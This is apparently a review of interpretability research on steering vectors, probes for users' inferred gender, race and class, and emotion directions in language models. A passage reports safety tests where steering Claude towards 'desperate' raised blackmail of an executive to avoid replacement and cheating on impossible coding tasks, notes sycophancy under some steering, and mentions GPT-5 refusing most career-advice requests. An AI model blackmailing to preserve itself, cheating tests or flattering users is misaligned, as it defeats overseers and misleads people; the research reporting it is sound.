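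*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* shows that the gap between decoding and steering varies widely. It learns a linear map between the activation for a thing, such as Tokyo, and the activation for its category, such as Japan, and uses the map to derive one direction per category. It counts decoding as successful if the right category scores highest, and steering as successful if subtracting the old category's direction and adding a new one makes the new category more probable than the old.

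| Model | Persons: decoded / steered | Organisms: decoded / steered | Research topics: decoded / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% / 69% | 90% / 65% | 69% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% / 64% | 75% / 53% | 53% / 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92% / 46% | 81% / 35% | 62% / 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% / 25% | 80% / 12% | 58% / 12% |

For organisms, decoding is only ten percentage points worse in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but the steering success rate falls from 65% to 12%. Even the low success rates depend on the specific directions used, since random edits of the same size succeeded only 0.14% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B.

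The same study contains an exception to the rule that averages steer better than trained classifiers. One baseline used the average activation of each category's members, so replacing one category with another amounted to adding a difference of means. This baseline steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully in 16% of cases, compared with 35% for a trained linear classifier and 56% for the study's own method. The classifier had an advantage because its training data included some of the test examples, but the result is still a reason to test the difference of means on each attribute before relying on it.

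### Why some steering vectors fail

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tested it on 500 other questions. Across all the sets, steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. The share in individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%.

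Braun found two measurements of the training activations that predicted which steering vectors would work. One is how closely the difference within each pair agrees with the average difference. Suppose one set has two pairs that differ by (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another has two pairs that differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both sets average to (1, 0) and so give the same steering vector, but the cosine similarity between each difference and the average is 0.98 in the first set and 0.32 in the second. Sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect. This connects two of Park and colleagues' senses of linear representation, because steering worked better when the pairs came closer to sharing one difference vector.

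The other measurement is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector:

d′ = (distance between the class means) / (typical standard deviation within a class).

In a set that was hard to steer, the classes overlapped heavily along the difference of means, but logistic regression found a direction that separated them with little overlap. Someone looking only at a probe's accuracy would therefore not have known that steering would fail.

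Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour's representation is not close to a single direction. The results fit that explanation, but a set of questions that mixed several behaviours would also produce low agreement, even if each behaviour had a good direction of its own. Splitting a hard set into narrower topics and computing a vector for each would help distinguish the two explanations.

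### Directions in a changing context

Researchers usually find a direction using one kind of prompt and then apply it to others. Braun trained vectors for each behaviour on seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular. No format was clearly better than the rest, though, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others. Different vectors can therefore have similar average effects, so a low similarity between two of them does not show that either is wrong.

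The relevant directions can also change with subject matter. In the study of hierarchies, the information that affected predictions lay in different subspaces for places, people and organisms, although it was arranged similarly within each. A direction for "belongs to this category" learned from places might therefore fail on people.

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how context changes the angle and relative length of a model's truth vector. The same approach could test a direction for a user's gender or mood over a long conversation, where the format and subject could change many times. Researchers would fit a probe on early turns, apply it unchanged to later ones, and compare it with a new probe fitted on those later turns. If only the new probe worked, the direction would have moved. If both failed, the attribute might still be decodable at other tokens. Steering would need a separate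 comparison, because the old probe might remain accurate after the matching steering vector had stopped working.

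## What models infer about a user's gender, race and class, 2024 to 2026

The direction from "king" to "queen" distinguishes words by gender. From 2024 onwards, researchers looked for directions that track attributes of the user, who may never mention their gender but leaves clues in a name, a job, a hobby or a way of phrasing requests. The main difficulty was separating a model's estimate of the user from its reaction to the user's words.

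### The dashboard study

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard built a chatbot dashboard that showed what the model appeared to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change these estimates. The display relied on linear probes in LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a reanalysis of published probing results, describes two kinds. "Reading" probes used activations that followed an added prompt asking the model about the user, and were 94% to 98% accurate. "Control" probes used activations at the end of the user's own message, were 91% to 96% accurate, and supplied the directions for steering.

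Members of the same group tested such steering on several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They shifted activations along a probe's weights while the models answered 120 requests. This changed the answers in the same way as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the model's estimate of a user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested also changed gradually.

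The accuracy of the 2024 probes does not establish that the probed model forms an estimate of its user, though it doesn't rule this out. A language model wrote the conversations after receiving instructions about the user's attributes, and Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that such conversations convey the attributes mostly through stereotypes. *How High Is 0.6?* tested how well the wording alone predicts the four attributes. Its classifier used only words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of characters, without any language model, and reached accuracies between 91% and 98%. The reading probes did slightly better than this classifier on three attributes and worse on education, while the control probes did worse on all four.

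Chen and colleagues later applied probes trained on synthetic conversations to Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender, and 89.5% of the predictions were correct. Quirks of the synthetic conversations can't easily explain this result. But a word-based classifier trained on the same conversations might also transfer to Reddit, so it would be a useful comparison.

The reading probes may also detect an inference that the model would not have made while answering an ordinary question, because their added prompt mentions the user's gender or age.

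### Decoys that separate the user from other people

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used explicit statements instead of role-play and did not ask the model about the user. They wrote 2,500 short messages in which users state their gender, race and class, with equal numbers for each combination. Each message also mentions another person with different attributes, as a decoy. They translated a quarter of all their prompts into ten other languages.

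The messages "I'm poor, my neighbour is rich" and "I'm rich, my neighbour is poor" contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words gives both the same score. A probe can tell them apart only if the activations reflect who is poor and who is rich.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted logistic regression probes to the last token's activation at every layer and kept the best layer, which was layer 20 of 40 in Magistral 24B and layer 33 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. For all three attributes, the AUC exceeded 0.98 in Magistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS 20B, and 0.92 in OLMo2-1B. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe in OLMo. The probes remained accurate for at least five more turns of conversation.

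The decoys don't exclude every shortcut. The two example sentences share all their words but differ in their pairs of adjacent words, since only one contains "I'm poor", so a classifier like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* might pass this test too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tried messages that leave less room for such shortcuts, including one in which a pregnant user describes how a poor Black man gave up his seat for her. The user states the man's gender but not her own. The probes still performed well on such messages.

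The distinction between a user and a text also applies to politics. Kim, Evans and Schein reported in 2025 that political perspective corresponds to approximately linear directions in activations. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites this result as evidence that ideology is more than a surface pattern in text. But a direction that represents a text's politics may not represent the user's, since the user may have pasted in an article to argue against it.

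### From stated attributes to names and jobs

The probes were trained on stated attributes, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could use them to test whether a hint affects activations in the same way as a statement. They first tested the 50 most common first names for each gender in US census records, and the most common surnames among Black and White Americans, 50 for each group. In Magistral, the gender probe separated men's first names from women's with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated the two groups of surnames with an AUC of 0.984.

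They then wrote messages in which users mentioned their job but no other personal attribute, with 25 messages for each of 50 occupations. The table gives the rank correlation between the probes' scores and US labour statistics.

| Model | Gender score and women's share of the occupation | Class score and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

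Class was also harder to recover for the everyday items in the survey by Kozlowski and colleagues. When respondents clearly rated one item above another, GPT-OSS ordered the pair the same way 80.3% of the time for gender and race, and 68.3% of the time for class. For the class associations of clothes, it agreed with respondents 51.2% of the time, about what guessing would give.

OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could compare the model's associations with their likely source. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, they measured how often the person doing a given job or sport was a woman. This share correlated with OLMo's gender score at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. They note that such correlations do not show that the text caused the associations.

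It is less certain that the scores for jobs describe the user. Word vectors already placed "nurse" and "receptionist" towards the female end of a gender direction without any user involved, so the word "nanny" could raise the score even if the model had inferred nothing about the writer. The training decoys make this less likely, but they trained the probe to ignore a neighbour's stated gender, not a neighbour's job. A direct test would compare "I work as a nanny" with "my neighbour works as a nanny". If both raised the score equally, the probe would be responding to the word.

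### Steering and career advice

To test whether these directions affect the models' answers, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added multiples of each direction while the models answered questions about the user. The gender direction shifted the models' guess of the user's first name between "Max" and "Luna". The race direction shifted their guess of where the user's parents came from between France and Nigeria, and the class direction shifted their guess of the user's neighbourhood between the South Bronx and Manhattan. All three answers changed gradually as the steering grew stronger. These results show that the models can use the directions to guess details about a user, but not that they use them when giving ordinary advice.

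Another experiment, without any steering, asked models to recommend either a stereotypically male job or a stereotypically female one. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests when users identified themselves as a man or a woman, but it answered when its stored "memory" of the user mentioned a sport instead. With sports associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time. The paper's text gives 62.5% for sports associated with women, but a caption suggests that this figure may count stereotypically female jobs, in which case the gap would be larger.

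GPT-5's activations are not public, so this result cannot show that a gender direction produced the advice. The model could also have linked a sport to a job directly, without inferring the user's gender. In GPT-OSS, a first name in the memory was enough to change which sports the model recommended. It suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and powerlifting and taekwondo more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

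Bouchaud and Ramaciotti caution that their prompts were synthetic, their categories were binary, and most of their material reflects American culture. Even the Chinese and French models reproduced American stereotypes, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to shared English-language training text.

### A gender vector without labelled data

A researcher who trains a probe normally has to know the right answer for every example. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, let the model's own output take the place of labels. They gave eight models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence described. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of female words such as "she" and "woman" as the next token, and subtracted those of male words:

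s = P(female words) − P(male words).

Sentences with s above 0.05 formed a female group, those below −0.05 a male group, and the rest a neutral group. Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the neutral group's average activation, h₀, from every activation h in the other two groups. They then calculated a weighted average for each group:

group vector = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s.

They scaled both group vectors to length 1, then subtracted the male vector from the female one. Under this weighting, a sentence with s = 0.8 counts eight times as much as one with s = 0.1. An ordinary difference of means would count them equally, even though the second sentence gives little information about how the model represents gender.

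On new sentences, an activation's position along the resulting vector correlated with s at 0.85 to 0.98. The difference of means gave correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. It tied with the weighted method in two models and did worse in the other six.

To reduce gender bias, Cyberey and colleagues changed each activation in proportion to its own component along the vector:

new h = h + λ × (component of h along the vector).

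Setting λ to −1 removes the component, and setting it to −2 reverses it. With λ = −1, the typical size of s fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo 12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the difference of means instead left it at 0.08 and 0.60, respectively. But many of the sentences state the person's gender, so part of the drop comes from the model no longer correctly identifying it.

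The vector may also reflect whether the model is about to produce a female or a male word, rather than an earlier estimate of gender. In three of the eight models, the method selected layer 37 of 40, the last layer it allowed, which is close to the output.

Results on other tasks suggest that the vector applies beyond that one question. Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what people with various first names do for a living, without mentioning gender. Women's names scored positive on the vector, men's names scored negative, and gender-neutral names tended to score closest to zero. After the edit, the model mentioned jobs such as "nurse" and "doctor" at more similar rates for men and women. On a test with missing pronouns, the vector's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for female pronouns, but nearly all the scores were shifted towards the female side. The researchers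 had to subtract the average activation for the new task before the edit worked well.

A follow-up, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), used the same approach to build a race vector from sentences in two American dialects. Those sentences are in the first person, so the race vector comes from how people write, whereas the gender vector comes from how others describe them.

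### How an occupation changes a name's gender

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) examined how context changes the gender that a model associates with a first name. They adapted Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. For nine word pairs such as she-he, they averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences and took the first principal component of the differences between the paired averages. This component explained 32% to 42% of the variance.

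They then tested 470 first names, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. Logistic regression on the full activations predicted a name's majority gender with 66% to 77% accuracy. Using only the position along the gender direction gave 68% to 81% accuracy, so in most of the models this one direction kept nearly all the gender information that could be extracted from the full activations with the classifier.

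The models' answers tracked the gender associated with a name more closely than the gender direction did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of answering "female" had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of the name's bearers who are women, measured on a ten-step scale, compared with 0.65 for the gender direction. In Mistral 7B, the two correlations were 0.91 and 0.40. A score on this direction can therefore understate what a model can infer about gender from a name.

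To add an occupation, An and colleagues used prompts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" These models read from left to right, so the activation at the second "Jody" can reflect the job, but the activation at the first cannot. From the first to the second, the activation moved towards the female end of the gender direction for jobs held mostly by women and towards the male end for jobs held mostly by men. The models' answers shifted in the same way. Ambiguous names such as Jody shifted the most, while strongly male or female names usually kept their gender.

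Names also influence which occupations the models predict. An and colleagues gave the models biographies with a missing name, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and asked for the person's occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. For each occupation, the researchers compared this bias with how closely the job's predicted probability followed the name's position on the gender direction. Across occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, but they clearly disagreed for some occupations. For example, Llama's accuracy on nurses depended strongly on the name's gender, but its activations reflected this only faintly.

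### Sign-off names and writing style

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found a case in which a name's gender had no measurable effect. They started with 427 real requests to chatbots for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which linguists have found to be more common in women's language. The other was more direct. Across four models, responses to the first style were generally easier to read and used simpler words, with the clearest differences for emails and job applications.

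Van Koevering and Field then added "Sign off as" and a name to each request, choosing from the ten most common men's names and the ten most common women's names in the 1990 US census. The name's gender did not significantly affect the complexity of the responses or their use of features such as hedges, while the effect of style remained about as large as before.

Van Koevering and Field also trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B. The probes identified the writing style with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the sign-off name with only 71.7%. They conclude that the model represents the name's gender without using it to generate the response. However, their tests of outputs used GPT-4 unless they stated otherwise, so the evidence about outputs probably comes from a different model than the evidence about activations.

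### Why names matter in some experiments and not in others

The three studies that decoded gender from names differed in the names they used, the activations they examined and the task.

| Study | Names | Activations | Gender decoded from names | Output affected by names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Most common for each gender | Last token of the message | AUC 0.989 in Magistral | Sports recommended to the user |
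| An and colleagues | 470, including ambiguous ones | The name itself | 66% to 77% accuracy | Occupation predicted from a biography |
| Van Koevering and Field | Most common for each gender | Average over the whole prompt | 71.7% accuracy | None found in work documents |

The choice of activations could account for much of the gap between the first study and the third, though AUC and accuracy are different measures. Van Koevering and Field averaged activations over every token, and the name came at the end. Llama processes text from left to right, so the activations before the name are identical whichever name follows. If a prompt has 40 tokens and the name can affect only the last two, averaging divides the name's effect by 20 and mixes it with variation from the other 38. Writing style changes words throughout the prompt, so averaging weakens its effect much less. A probe on the last token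 would show whether 71.7% understates what Llama represents about the name.

The style probes did no better than chance on token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. This is odd because averaged embeddings reflect which words a prompt contains, and the two styles differ in words such as "maybe" and "we". The probes may have been a poor fit at that level, which is another reason for caution about the exact figures.

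The name also had a different role in each study. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test, the memory explicitly gave the user's first name. "Sign off as Mary" only specifies the name at the bottom of a letter, which the user could be writing for a colleague. The tasks differed too. Gender stereotypes are more obviously relevant to recommending a sport than to scheduling a meeting, so the same gender signal could influence one answer and not the other.

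A user's writing style can affect a model's response without any inference about gender. In one of Van Koevering and Field's examples, a direct request for an email produced a finished draft. A request beginning "Let's compose an email together" produced an offer of help and a first draft to build on, which is a sensible reply to an invitation to collaborate.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that dialect can directly affect a model's advice, even when the model doesn't infer the user's race from it. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race and gender through names, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and also signalled race through dialect. Separately, they asked the models to infer the user's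 race. Llama 3.1 8B identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label, but only 4.7% to 11.2% of the time from a name. OLMo 2 7B never inferred that a user was Black from African American Vernacular English, yet dialect changed its advice more than the other two models' advice.

With the signal and the prompt's reading level held constant, GPT-5.2 still recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White. The race the researchers signalled made no significant difference after they controlled for the model's inference. Names may therefore have little effect on average because models seldom draw a firm conclusion from them, while dialect and style can change the answer through the wording.

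Researchers could use patching to separate these routes. They could take the two versions of a request in Van Koevering and Field's experiment and swap only the component of the activations along a gender direction. If the response changed as it does when the style changes, the style would be acting at least partly through gender. Van Koevering and Field's experiment cannot show this because they replaced the whole activation, which in an early layer is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt.

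### Stated identity and natural conversation

Users sometimes state their gender and then discuss topics that models associate with another gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this with scripted conversations in which users introduced themselves and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained what users had said about themselves. When the topics clashed with the stated identity, the inferred gender shifted towards the stereotype in all three models tested. For example, after a man discussed clothing design and similar hobbies, Gemma 2 9B treated him as a woman. Steering along the probe's weights towards the stated identity counteracted the shift.

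In these conversations, a statement and a stereotype moved the same probe. This supports Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that the two affect activations in similar ways. In both studies, however, the researchers wrote the users' messages. By contrast, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on explicit cues were almost perfect on similar examples but failed to predict what the model had inferred about users from natural conversations. Probes trained on those inferences transferred much better in both directions.

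Probes trained on indirect cues can pick up correlations specific to their training data. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compared race probes trained on explicit labels with race probes trained on a patient's language or country. The direct and indirect probes relied on partly overlapping neurons, but the indirect probe for "White" responded strongly to Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data.

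## From one sentiment direction to many emotion directions, 2025 to 2026

A direction that runs from negative to positive puts fear, anger and grief at the same end, although they lead people to act very differently. Psychologists usually describe emotions with at least two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to intense). Fear and grief both have low valence but differ in arousal. By 2026, researchers were extracting a separate direction for each of many emotions, and the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 began to look like one dimension of a larger space.

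### 171 emotion vectors in Claude

The most extensive study comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each one. With 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, this made 205,200 stories. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they calculated

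emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average across all emotions.

This is a difference of means, with all the emotions together as the comparison. To remove variation unrelated to emotion, the researchers also ran the model on neutral conversations, found the principal components that explained half the variance there, and projected those components out of every vector.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised activation along the "terrified" vector in late layers.

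The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of the variance, and the second explained 15%. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. Valence is thus the largest single dimension, but the two components together leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this structure surprising, since even simple word embeddings might show it, and treated it as a check that the vectors were sensible.

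They also asked whose emotion the vectors represent. In dialogues where they varied the two speakers' emotions independently, the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. The same two sets applied whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one, without fixed, separate directions for the user and itself.

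Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that tracks a character's mood throughout a conversation. A probe trained to detect unexpressed emotions did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

### What steering with emotions does

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, and "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly (0.85)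 with how well that vector had predicted preferences without steering.

They then tried the vectors in two safety tests. In the blackmail test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The other test gives the model programming tasks whose requirements it cannot meet honestly, so it has to admit failure or cheat. The table shows one blackmail scenario and one programming task, with a steering vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

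| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, moving from strong steering against "desperate" to strong steering towards it raised cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

A single positive-negative axis would not predict the effects of steering. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

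### Replications on open models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, almost the same as in Claude. The correlation with valence was 0.72. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but it appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

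Part of the structure was already present in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. At that stage, the correlation was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. Some of the valence dimension therefore comes from the individual words in the stories, while arousal depends more on later processing.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models with only nine stories per emotion. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best values from more than 30 layers, which makes the comparison with Claude's 0.81 somewhat generous. Arousal depended heavily on who wrote the stories. Its correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with stories by Gemma, but only 0.17 and 0.21 with stories by Apertus.

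The two models also differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus it was almost absent from the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma it peaked early, at layer 16 with Gemma's stories, and then faded, although the arrangement of the emotions changed little. This suggests that Gemma's later layers still carried information about valence, but no longer as the largest dimension. In both models the valence direction shifted between layers, so a direction found in one layer may not work in another.

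Neither replication tested steering. *Under Pressure* (2026) did, but with only four prompts, which offered a choice between a proper solution and a shortcut. In a model with 2 billion parameters, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8%. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the vectors had the opposite effects. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derived emotion vectors from images and added them to the model's activations. Each vector made the model more likely to name the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to name the others. Random vectors of equal size did not produce this pattern. The result supports a causal role in recognising emotions, a much narrower claim than the one about blackmail and cheating.

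### A valence axis from nine emotions

If valence is the main way in which emotions differ, it should be possible to find it without labelling any text as positive or negative. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, did this with a short recipe:

1. Take nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral.
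2. Write a short story that evokes each one, and generate 50 paraphrases of it.
3. Run the paraphrases through the model, keep the last token's activation at the second-to-last layer, and average these activations within each category.
4. Subtract the mean of the nine averages from each of them, and take the first principal component of the result. Choose its sign so that joy is positive.

Suppose the averages for joy, amusement, anger and sadness were (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 36 and those of the second add up to 4, so the first principal component is (1, 0), which separates the pleasant emotions from the unpleasant ones.

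In Qwen3-4B, a sentence's position along this axis predicted the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, the version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with positive and negative labels, with an AUC of 0.832. A logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled examples reached 0.837. In a comparison of 14 models, the axes of different Qwen3 sizes had an average correlation of 0.995, while the average between model families was 0.585. The method failed in three older, small models.

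The first component is valence only if the categories differ more in valence than in anything else. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) applied the same method to recordings of brain activity and got an axis with joy and fear at the same end, which looks more like arousal than valence. The method also needs passages of text. With only the nine emotion words as input, the axis from a Llama 3 model predicted sentiment no better than chance.

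### Two ways of removing the axis

Radwan and colleagues tested how much of Qwen3-4B's information about sentiment lies along the axis. A logistic regression on the full activations had an AUC of 0.909. After they projected out the axis, a newly trained regression reached 0.907. Removing random directions had even less effect, so the axis does carry some information about sentiment, but a linear probe could learn nearly all of it from the rest of the activations.

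A direction can therefore predict sentiment well on its own even when a new probe does almost as well without it. This does not show that sentiment needs many directions. The theorem behind LEACE implies that projecting out just one, the difference of means between positive and negative reviews, would leave a new probe with nothing to learn from the training examples. Since the new probe did almost as well after the valence axis was removed, that axis must differ from the difference of means. "The" sentiment direction could thus refer to the main difference between emotions, the average difference between good and bad reviews, or the weights of the best probe, and these may differ.

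In a separate paper, Radwan reports much larger effects from removing the axis while the model runs. Radwan projects the axis out of every token's activation at every layer, then classifies SST-2 sentences with a logistic regression trained on the unaltered model.

| Model | Accuracy before | After removing the axis | Average loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | 0.15 points |
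| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 0.08 points |

These results are compatible with the tiny drop in Qwen3-4B, even apart from the difference in models. Suppose each activation records sentiment twice, as (a, a), and a classifier reads only the first number. Removing that number reduces the classifier to guessing, but a new classifier can use the second. Radwan did not retrain the classifier after removing the axis, so its drop in accuracy measures how much it relied on the axis, not how much sentiment information remained.

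Removing the axis may also have lowered accuracy without changing how the classifier ranked the sentences. If most activations have a large component along the axis, setting it to zero shifts all the classifier's scores the same way and can push nearly every sentence to one side of the threshold. Removing a random direction would rarely cause such a shift. Setting the component to its average instead, as Tigges and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

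Radwan interprets the losses as causal evidence, but they were measured on an added classifier, not on the model's own answers. Steering tests the model's output more directly. Adding the axis during generation changed the tone of the text in four Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 between steering strength and sentiment. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlations were below 0.05. The axis therefore failed to steer the model family that had the largest loss when it was removed.

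### How much sentiment the emotion vectors contain

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from November, compared emotions and sentiment in the same models and also measured the models' own answers. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and built vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 Reddit comments that people had labelled with a single emotion. Each vector is the average for one emotion minus the average of the other seven.

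Projecting a text's activation onto the eight vectors reduces it to eight scores. Logistic regressions on these scores recovered much of the sentiment information that a probe could extract from the full activation, particularly for tweets.

| Model and texts | Eight emotion scores | Random directions | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 88.66% | 53.11% | 91.70% |
| 3B, tweets | 90.70% | 54.22% | 93.46% |
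| 0.5B, film reviews | 81.88% | 63.08% | 89.11% |
| 3B, film reviews | 79.13% | 62.00% | 91.28% |

Khan and colleagues also measured how much of the sentiment direction, calculated as the difference of means between positive and negative texts, lies within the space of the emotion vectors:

coverage = (length of its projection onto the emotion space)² / (its full length)².

The space spanned by the eight emotion vectors contained between 40% and 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same dimension. The sentiment direction therefore overlaps heavily with the emotion space but lies partly outside it, at an angle of about 35 to 50 degrees.

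Khan and colleagues computed a single valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotion directions from the average of the four positive ones. Its cosine similarity with the sentiment direction was only 0.04 to 0.23, rising to between 0.55 and 0.72 after they removed the main component of neutral text. Even then, projecting out the valence direction would leave the sentiment direction with 70% to 83% of its length. If the axis in Qwen3-4B was similarly aligned, this would help explain why removing it made so little difference to a retrained probe.

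Steering along the cleaned valence direction changed the models' preference for the answer "positive" over "negative" more than any of 50 random directions did. The sentiment direction had an even larger effect in every comparison, though the difference was small on tweets.

Removing the whole emotion space from one layer reduced the models' accuracy on tweets by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points, while removing random spaces reduced it by less than one point. But the emotion space contains a much larger part of each activation than a random space does, so removing it changes the activation more. When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down to match the size of the random edits, accuracy fell by 2.39 points more than with random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically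 significant after correction for multiple tests. The scaled-down edit typically left more than half of the emotion component in place, which makes this a strict comparison.

The models' answers about tweets therefore depend on something in the emotion space. But that space overlaps so much with the sentiment direction that the experiment cannot show whether the models use emotions to judge sentiment or both measurements capture the same information.

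### A bent arrangement of emotions

All these methods treat emotions as points in a space with straight axes. Choi and Weber tested that assumption in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments, kept the activations for correct answers, and trained a linear probe to distinguish each pair of emotions. They used each probe's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, so emotions that are easier to tell apart count as farther apart.

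Maps drawn from these distances were V-shaped, with neutral near the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Psychologists have found a similar shape in human ratings, because very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed the same shape.

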